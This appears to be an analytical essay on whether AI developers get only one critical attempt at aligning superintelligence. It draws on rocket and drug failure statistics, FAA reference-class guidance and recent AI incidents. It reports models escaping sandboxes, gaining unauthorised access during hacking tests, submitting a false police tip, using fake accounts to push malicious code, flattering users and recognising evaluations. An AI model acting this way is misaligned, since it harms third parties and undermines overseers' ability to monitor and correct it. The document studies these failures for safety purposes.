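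Small steps do not necessarily make the next step safer. One commenter on *Irretrievability* illustrates this with the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the planned yield, and then a fifth, would not have made the full-sized bomb any safer. People who want to approach superintelligence gradually need to explain how each step reduces the danger of the next.

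Critics of Yudkowsky accept much of this but expect more of the lessons from earlier systems to carry over. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, suggests that AI may try to deceive people before it is good at it, which would let developers practise on AIs that deceive badly. Carlsmith adds that developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from that.

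Marks also agrees with Christiano that stories of AI takeover often feature an AI much cleverer than it needs to be. The first AI that could take over would probably be barely able to do so. If so, the last safe system and the first dangerous one may be fairly similar, and lessons from one are more likely to apply to the other.

Yudkowsky replies that he meant people may not learn enough, not that they can learn nothing. His example is the Maginot Line, which France began building in 1929 after learning a great deal from the First World War. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and Yudkowsky thinks they would easily have held in the earlier war. The French did not extend the line along the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would have left time to bring up troops. The Germans,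 protected by aircraft, crossed faster than that, and France fell.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders compares the critics to someone who, when an artist asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money. The comparison would be fair if the critics claimed only that experiments teach something, but Marks goes further in a later comment on *Irretrievability*. He expects preparation with weaker AI to reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially, and thinks any forecast that ignores this preparation will be much less accurate. How much the preparation helps would depend on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones.

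The historical examples do not show how much people can learn, because the people in them ignored or never looked for evidence they could have had. French commanders disregarded war games in which Germany came through the Ardennes. Engineers could have tested Mars Observer's valves before launch. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people had calculated how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions in which Chernobyl's later did. Officials thought the technical fix was too expensive, so they banned those conditions in the manual instead, although the operators could not easily tell when they were approaching them.

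These cases suggest that careful developers could learn more than the French or Soviet authorities did. They also give little reason to expect that developers in a hurry will be careful. They cannot show how much developers would still not know after making good use of every safe test.

A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ somehow between a test and real use, but only some differences matter. An American toaster plugged into an Australian socket would probably burn out, because the voltage is about twice as high. One relevant difference can be enough to cause failure, and a defender of Yudkowsky argues that it probably would be enough with superintelligence.

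Yudkowsky thinks it is absurd to expect the change from safe AI to dangerous AI to be smaller than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. He may well be right, but he does not measure the change, and a large change can still leave the important things the same. Another commenter draws on forecasting research to argue that hardly anything is unique, and that anyone who predicts a sudden break with all earlier experience should have to justify it.

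The chance of disaster depends on how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to a superintelligence. Suppose that a superintelligence built without those lessons would cause disaster 90% of the time. The chance would fall to 45% if the lessons removed half of the risk, and to 4.5% if they removed 95% of it. Someone could accept the first two premises and defend either figure. Marks and another commenter both conclude that the disagreement is about quantities and that *Irretrievability* does not settle it. They are right, because examples of failed transfer show only that transfer can fail.

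### Whether first attempts usually fail

*Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* bases the fourth premise on the poor record of new software. Other fields look similar, since 45% of new rockets fail on their first flight, as do most first landers. But most of these failures were recoverable, at least for the organisation or country that suffered them, so the rates probably overstate how often builders with only one try would fail.

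The rates also mostly count performance failures, whereas the argument concerns an irreversible disaster. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does ask for more than a harmless AI. It must be able to carry out a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, without killing everyone itself. An AI that did nothing useful would fail that test, but its developers could try again if nobody else had built a dangerous one first. The relevant figure is therefore the rate of unrecoverable failure, which can be tiny even where performance failures are common, as with new drugs.

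MIRI answers that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could use up what people need to live without hating them. If this is right, a mistake about an AI's goals that would otherwise only make it perform badly becomes unrecoverable. But the conclusion then rests mostly on a theory about how AI will behave, rather than on the record of rockets and software.

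The record of first attempts could also be too encouraging. Yudkowsky argues that good engineers succeed partly because they refuse hopeless projects. In his example, an aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that safely stopped ageing would say that nobody knows what such a virus would look like. Space probes, by contrast, start from designs that should work according to well-understood science. He thinks superintelligence is more like the virus, because AI developers understand so little of what happens inside their systems. Tables of first attempts contain few such projects, since sensible engineers do not start them.

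A team's chances depend on its attitude as well as its knowledge. Yudkowsky doubts that a team would have even a 10% chance of landing a probe if it thought software updates had made the probe safe. A former aerospace engineer roughly estimated that a clever, well-funded team that paid no attention to what might go wrong would have a 6 to 12% chance of building a working upper stage for a rocket, and a 2 to 4% chance of building a working lander. If the two are treated as independent, the combined chance is about 0.3%. These numbers are guesses, but it is plausible that such a team would do far worse than the 33% success rate of first landers.

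The Maginot Line is an awkward example for the fourth premise, because Germany also had only one attempt and its plan worked. A commenter on *Irretrievability* notes that one side often wins a war, so having a single attempt cannot by itself make failure likely. An AI that wanted to take over might also get only one attempt, because people who caught it could retrain it or shut it down. This happens to the AI Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Another commenter adds that a single contest gives the weaker side a better chance than a best-of-five match does. This advantage is small if the other side is far stronger.

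Objections like these lead some readers to accept that an AI takeover is a danger but not that it is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls a takeover plausible and rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. According to Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

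### A plan to turn one attempt into many

In 2025 *Putting up Bumpers*, by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposed a way to get more attempts. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and examine it with many methods, such as inspecting its internal workings and giving it opportunities to misbehave. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They would release the model only when the warning signs had stopped, and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

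The plan depends on the hypotheses that the warnings will stop after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model that no longer sets them off is very likely to be aligned. Bowman is not certain of either, but expects AI to advance too quickly for anyone to develop a proper theory of alignment first.

Repeating the process can weaken the second hypothesis. Suppose the checks always pass an aligned model and wrongly pass 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one run in a hundred produces an aligned model, about 83% of the models that pass will be misaligned. A long series of failed rounds should therefore make developers more suspicious of the model that finally passes, because it suggests that their training rarely works. The risk is greater if their changes teach models to hide the signs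 of misalignment without removing its cause.

Bowman recognises this problem and proposes using more kinds of checks. He thinks developers might repeat the process thousands of times without harm if they did all the checks he lists very well, but that even a handful of rounds might be too many with only two or three. Six independent checks that each missed half of all misaligned models would together miss only one in 64. But Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and checks on AI may also fail together if they share a blind spot. Bowman proposes that researchers try to build misaligned models that get past all the checks, though he admits that failing to do so would be only indirect evidence of safety.

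The plan is meant for AI at about the level of human experts. Bowman expects both hypotheses to become less reliable with much more capable systems, which might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then aligned AIs will be doing much of the safety work. One commenter on *Irretrievability* thinks most of the hope lies in handing the problem over to AI in this way, which makes it hard to say which step is the first critical attempt. It might be the handover, the first moment when AIs acting together could take over, or the superintelligence they later build.

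Trying again before release is much cheaper than losing a rocket, and the proposal would probably remove many faults. It does not remove the critical attempt, because developers eventually have to trust a system they can no longer rewind. How safe that is depends on how well the results of all the earlier rounds carry over to that system.

Rewinding also takes time, and competitors may not wait. Kokotajlo reports that in several of his group's war games, AIs warned the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next generation without a pause. The people playing the company heads overruled them because they feared falling behind. A war game is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but real companies do face this pressure. Bowman accepts that his plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

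### Whether slower change would help

AI could improve quickly and still change society slowly, because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology. They might then have years to find and correct problems at each stage.

Slow adoption would weaken the third premise, because each new use of AI would differ less from the ones before it. It would also help most with Carlsmith's long-term type of advantage, in which people can deal with one power-seeking agent before the next appears.

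Yudkowsky replies that gradual change can still be too fast. The German army crossed the French border one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild the Maginot Line between the first battalion and the second. A commenter on his essay restates the problem in terms of control theory, the engineering of keeping systems on course. People lose control when a system goes wrong faster than they can correct it. France expected the Germans to advance more slowly, and its own troops to respond more quickly, than they did.

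The two speeds could differ greatly from place to place. Hospitals and banks may take years to adopt a new AI system, and their caution would protect their patients and customers from many of its faults. But that caution would do little to stop an AI that tried to seize control from inside the company that built it.

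## What AI releases so far have shown

AI companies routinely release a model, learn what is wrong with it from tests and complaints, and release a better one a few months later. Superintelligence might make this kind of correction impossible, but the releases so far can show how well it works when companies get another try.

### Faults that testing missed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

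OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to give answers that score well. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had limited flattery.

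Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured whether they liked the model, but most people like flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and its other results were good, so it released the update. By 27 April the complaints were clear enough that engineers changed the model's standing instructions late that night. The next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

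In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the problem to an update on 7 July that brought back instructions the company had retired. xAI disabled the chatbot after 16 hours, removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

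The retired instructions may not be the whole explanation. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had told Grok days earlier not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. Czopek describes four incidents of false or offensive posts, so whatever xAI changed after the earlier ones did not prevent the later ones.

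Both companies noticed within a few days, but Anthropic took far longer to find a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

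The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that their website had marked it as spam, so it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other unwanted actions on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing its training to discourage this and has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

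Anthropic took even longer to notice a break-in during a hacking test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four times Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and had access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

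| Fault | Began | Company noticed or acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | Up to 81 days |
| Break-in during a hacking test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

We can't estimate the typical delay from four well-publicised cases, but the difference between them has an obvious explanation. Grok and GPT-4o misbehaved in front of a huge number of users, who complained, while the other two faults happened in automated runs that apparently nobody was reading. If companies give AI agents longer tasks with less supervision, more of their faults are likely to happen where nobody is looking.

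Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a program now monitors for models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Evidence that correction works

Developers often run an AI agent inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits the files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic tests what its models do when a sandbox has a deliberate weakness. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3%.

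A fall by a factor of more than 12 is large, and the fault had already caused trouble outside the laboratory. But the models still do not always stay inside their sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though once they do, they misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

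Developers can also fix problems by changing a model's environment, which is quicker than retraining the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried measures such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they run. These measures cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would mean that a model that had done so in 30% of cases would do so in about 1%.

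Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on some older tests, in which models from several companies had resorted to blackmail. But its researchers have since found other misbehaviour, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program (Anthropic). We can't tell from this whether the newer models have more faults or the researchers have become better at finding them. The same doubt arose about the encryption designs that broke after NIST selected them.

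### Models that recognise a test

Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are reassuring only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

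A model's awareness that it may be in a test does not necessarily change its behavior, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal workings for signs that this awareness affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests on Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

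That missing information matters a great deal for the sandbox results. Suppose awareness of a test affects a share *a* of runs, and the model never misbehaves in those runs. If the measured rate of misbehaviour across all runs is *m*, the rate among unaffected runs is *m* / (1 − *a*).

With *m* at 3.1% and *a* at 43%, the result is 5.4%, a large improvement on 39%. With *a* at 96%, it is 78%, which is no improvement. The figures come from different tests, so neither result estimates how Mythos 5.2 behaves in ordinary use. Using 96% is very pessimistic, since it assumes that a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test. But until somebody measures the effect of awareness, the sandbox results alone cannot rule out that possibility.

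Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse if the model concludes that nothing around it is real. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

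In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so mistaken belief does not fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited the transcript of an earlier incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging that real harm was more likely (Anthropic). The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

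Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. This seems right, because recent models suspect a test so often that a developer who accepted that excuse could dismiss almost any bad result.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence because models should have less reason to suspect a test there, but the police tip shows that a fault can go unnoticed in such records for a long time.

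### Whether good behaviour carries over

The case for learning from weaker AI depends on transfer, and there is now some direct evidence about it. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. It also helped to train the models on documents about how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well.

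The same researchers tried the more obvious method of training models on cases like those in the test. This improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. A developer who had looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

Some researchers have become more optimistic because developers have been able to correct so many problems. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, Adrià Garriga-Alonso explains why he left a job in AI safety. He thinks existing methods will be enough, because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no new model to be far enough ahead of the others to take over, because models are so expensive to build and have improved so smoothly. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

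Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, also thinks developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. But he told Transformer that they were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability. Every fault described above came from a model that people could still examine and correct, so these cases don't show whether Garriga-Alonso or Greenblatt is right.

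### Why past releases give no reliable base rate

Developers already use past releases as a reference class. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one argument that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. That experience is relevant but hard to turn into a probability.

There is no agreed count of AI releases or incidents. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which an analyst could count as five releases or one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they could count as two releases or one. Known incidents are those that a company noticed and chose to disclose, or that happened in public.

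The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic's largest search found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. Its first search found three in about 141,000, or one in 47,000. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI's rate is about 25 million times the rate in Anthropic's largest search, though both come from tests of the same company's models. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude had no opportunity to break into anything, while AISI asked it to hack and gave it internet access. Someone about to run a similar exercise would badly underestimate the risk if they relied on the rate from the largest search.

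Successive models are also far from independent. A company usually builds a new model with much the same methods and people as the last one, so a weakness in those methods can affect them all. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so counting more developers may not help much. If the outcomes of *n* releases have an average correlation of *ρ*, they give about as much information about a shared failure rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent releases. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but twenty releases would be equivalent to about four independent ones if it were 0.2, and about two if it were 0.5.

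No AI release has yet caused the failure that matters most, an unrecoverable loss of control over the model. Some effects of the faults above may be permanent, for example if someone acted on an impulse that GPT-4o encouraged, but in every case people could still change the model or switch it off. A hundred independent releases without an unrecoverable failure would normally justify 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 3%. For AI, they would justify less confidence, because many earlier models were probably too weak to cause such a failure whatever their aims.

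Anthropic accepts part of this objection in its risk report. Among the limitations it lists are that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the hacking incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the November models. But he expects models' abilities in biology to improve abruptly at some point, and doubts that Anthropic's tests would reveal this in advance.

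### New limits in late 2026

Anthropic has cut off internet access during tests. It says AISI has also stopped allowing live access as standard in its hacking exercises.

Anthropic also gives some users more access than others to its most capable models. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards (Anthropic). Because the model was better at hacking than earlier ones, Anthropic set Fable's filters cautiously and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It kept this arrangement for the November models, but Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Pogorelec). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

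These measures are meant to keep mistakes correctable by limiting how far a model can act before people have examined it. They resemble the stages of a drug trial, except that an AI model can cause harm before the first planned stage. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in what was supposed to be a closed test, so the model's first use under real conditions was accidental. Cutting off the internet during testing deals with this problem more directly than a cautious release does.

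A 14-day wait may not allow enough time for examination. It is longer than OpenAI and xAI took to notice their chatbots' faults, but those chatbots had an enormous audience. It is much shorter than the seven months that passed before Anthropic found the January break-in. Being able to stop a model in 35 seconds helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

In its August risk report, Anthropic considers it likely that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent one from misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.

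## Which past cases resemble a new AI system

Earlier AI models are the obvious comparison for a new one, but most were probably too weak to cause the failure people fear most. Writers on AI therefore also look to rockets, space probes, reactors and wars. The choice matters because 45% of new rockets have failed on their first flight, while only about one in 1,550 first-in-human drug trials has ended in disaster.

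### The reference-class problem

In the 19th century, the logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine in ten English people but helped nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both rates could be true, yet they support opposite conclusions about whether an English person with tuberculosis should live there.

Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, that would be English people with tuberculosis in Madeira, if anyone had followed enough of them. But every added detail leaves fewer cases, and a complete description of the patient fits nobody else. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. For example, a start-up's first rocket might use a well-tried engine. Start-ups'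 first rockets and rockets with well-tried engines have different failure rates, and neither class contains the other.

Treating probability as a personal degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem, as Hájek argues. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies the point to medicine. A doctor who treats a patient's risk as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape it.

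*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistics can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once. A hospital that predicts risks for thousands of patients can check its predictions against outcomes in many overlapping groups. But the paper concludes that statistical tools alone cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and the first critical attempt with AI is an individual case.

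Choosing a reference class requires some idea of what causes the outcome. *Meta question here*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that reference classes work because things that look alike also tend to share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. New rockets look alike in having few past flights, and they fail because they still contain faults that more flights would have exposed. Whether their record applies to AI depends on whether AI systems fail for similar reasons.

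### Reference class tennis

Each side in a disagreement about the future of AI can name a class of past cases that supports its view. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls this "reference class tennis" and gives three examples from a debate about AI that improves itself.

| Who chose the class | Past cases | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| A critic on the same forum | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing will happen, since such beliefs have allegedly never come true |
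| The economist Robin Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Growth will speed up again, with a doubling every one or two weeks |
| Yudkowsky, if forced to play | The origin of life and the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative" |

Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that they chose the right reference class. Yudkowsky contrasts this with students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had with earlier work. Their record was an excellent guide because the new essay differed from the old ones no more than the old ones differed from one another. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. In a 2005 message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he had already argued that an outside view needs a source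 where people can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the debate and had kept discussing Yudkowsky's arguments long after making that forecast. In his view, every forecast relies on some abstraction, and people should compare how reliable different abstractions have been, including Yudkowsky's own, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is reasonable, because arguments about causes can fail too, and there is usually no record of how often they have.

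Yudkowsky's standard also applies to his own examples. Superintelligence surely differs from Mars Observer far more than Mars Observer differed from other probes, so he cannot use the failure rate of past probes to estimate the failure rate for AI.

A class wide enough to include new rockets, drugs, ciphers and dams is of little use for estimating how likely a new AI system is to fail, because failure rates within it run from well under 1% to more than 90%. Such a class could still meet the standard, since its members differ so much from one another that AI might not stand out among them.

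In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase, though he had once encouraged them to use the outside view more. He had heard it used for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive among the things people call an outside view and also among those they call an inside view, which means reasoning from the details of a case. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involved a reference class.

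Kokotajlo worried mainly that people were giving hunches unearned credibility by calling them "the outside view". Experiments support forecasts based on the record of similar cases, but not hunches that share the name. He has no objection to reference classes, and if people use that term instead, listeners will naturally ask which class they mean and why it is the best one. One commenter on the post preferred a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", because there is nearly always more than one.

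### How a regulator chooses similar rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, has to choose which past vehicles to compare a new rocket with. Before the rocket flies, somebody must estimate how likely it is to fail and drop debris on people. Under US rules (eCFR), the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights must reflect all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances".

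In 2000 the FAA had proposed a simpler method, with a fixed 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) calls that method rigid and instead lists five signs of similarity: the design, how the developer built and tested the rocket, the team's experience, the launch company's record with similar rockets, and the country. The guide warns that there may be too few launches to group them by all five. It mainly uses experience, because newcomers had failed in eight of 11 launches and experienced developers in five of 18, one fewer than in The Space Review's count.

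The FAA also told analysts to be cautious and start from the upper end of a range around the observed failure rate, chosen so that the true rate had a 20% chance of being higher. This raises the estimate from 73% to about 86% for newcomers, and from 28% to about 40% for experienced developers.

In August 2025 the FAA invited comments on more detailed guidance (*Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025)). The draft, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, describes an acceptable five-step method for analyzing the probability of failure.

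1. Choose criteria for which past vehicles and flights count as similar.
2. Divide those flights into phases in the same way as the new vehicle's flight.
3. Decide how to score each flight as a success, a failure or a partial failure.
4. Check that the criteria make a real difference to the failure rate.
5. Settle the final set of flights, and give less weight to those that are less similar.

The criteria in the first step fall into three groups. The first covers the vehicle, including its propellants and how much of its technology has flown before. The second covers the company's approach to reliability, because firms that "fail fast" lose more of their early rockets than firms that try to remove weaknesses before launch. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's tests, so the FAA suggests using indirect evidence such as the value of the cargo. A company that carries astronauts has probably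 been more careful than one that carries nothing. The third group covers the organisation, including its safety culture, training and staff turnover. Only relevant experience counts, so a record with amateur rockets does not make a company experienced at reaching orbit.

To illustrate the fourth step, the FAA sorted the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators according to whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand new.

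| Group | Flights | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| "Medium" | 27 | 4 | 15% |
| "Low" | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| All | 67 | 19 | 28% |

For each group, the analyst draws a curve showing how plausible each possible failure rate is, given the results. The curve for the "high" group barely overlaps the others, so that group should be a separate class. The other two curves largely coincide, and the "medium" group even failed slightly less often than the "low" one, so the analyst should merge these two groups. Together they had nine failures in 53 flights, or 17%.

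This check protects against criteria that sound sensible but make no difference. It does not fully protect against luck, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 67 flights will find one that seems to matter. The FAA therefore also requires a logical reason for each criterion, which rules out, for example, putting every fourth flight in its own class, even if that grouping fit the data.

Weights in the last step run from 0, for a past flight with no similarity to the new one, to 1, for an equivalent flight. The FAA advises lowering a past flight's weight if little is publicly known about it. Different phases of a flight can also have different classes of past flights. The record of capsules may be useful for the most stressful part of a winged spacecraft's return to Earth, but not for its glide to the runway.

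A launch company has an interest in choosing flattering comparisons. The rules limit this by requiring the company to describe its method, which the FAA can reject. A forecaster who chooses a reference class for AI usually faces no such check.

### The same comparison for AI

The table below compares seven kinds of past case on six features that could affect how a first attempt turns out. The entries describe typical cases, but some rows also include very different ones.

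| | Novelty | Realistic testing beforehand | Repair after the start | Opponent | Tested theory | Spread of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | From added boosters to a wholly new design | Good for parts, poor for the whole flight | Almost none | No | Strong | People near the flight path |
| Space probes | Often built for one mission | Partial | By radio only | No | Strong | Usually only the probe |
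| Chips | New circuits, familiar methods | Extensive simulation | Redesign before sale | Not usually | Strong | Users of the product |
| Security systems | New designs, partly familiar mathematics | Years of public attacks | Replacement, but leaked secrets stay leaked | Yes | Partial | Everyone who relies on them |
| Drugs | Often a new substance | Animals, then small groups of people | Stop giving the drug | No | Weak | Usually only patients |
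| Plants and dams | From none to several unproven steps | Samples and small models | Often possible | No | Strong for liquids, weaker for solids and soil | The site, or a whole valley |
| Earlier AI releases | Usually a changed version of the last model | Extensive, but models may recognise tests | Retrain or withdraw | Sometimes | Weak | Many users, so far in limited ways |

Analysts can check whether a feature changes how often rockets fail, but they cannot do the same for an unrecoverable loss of control caused by AI, the outcome that matters most, because it has not yet happened. The evidence that these features matter comes from other fields. RAND found, for example, that each unproven step lowered a chemical plant's output, and newcomers to rocketry fail more than experienced developers. Assuming that the same features matter as much for AI requires a further judgement.

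People also disagree about how a much more capable AI would compare on every one of the six.

**Novelty.** The FAA treats a rocket as new, or gives its history less weight, after a meaningful change in size or a large gain in performance. Fixes made after an accident usually don't count as such a change. By analogy, a much larger and more capable AI model would be new, but a corrected version of an old model would not. People who expect AI to improve gradually could reply that even a new generation of models shares most of its methods with the last, like an old rocket with extra boosters, and new versions of existing rockets fail far less often than new designs.

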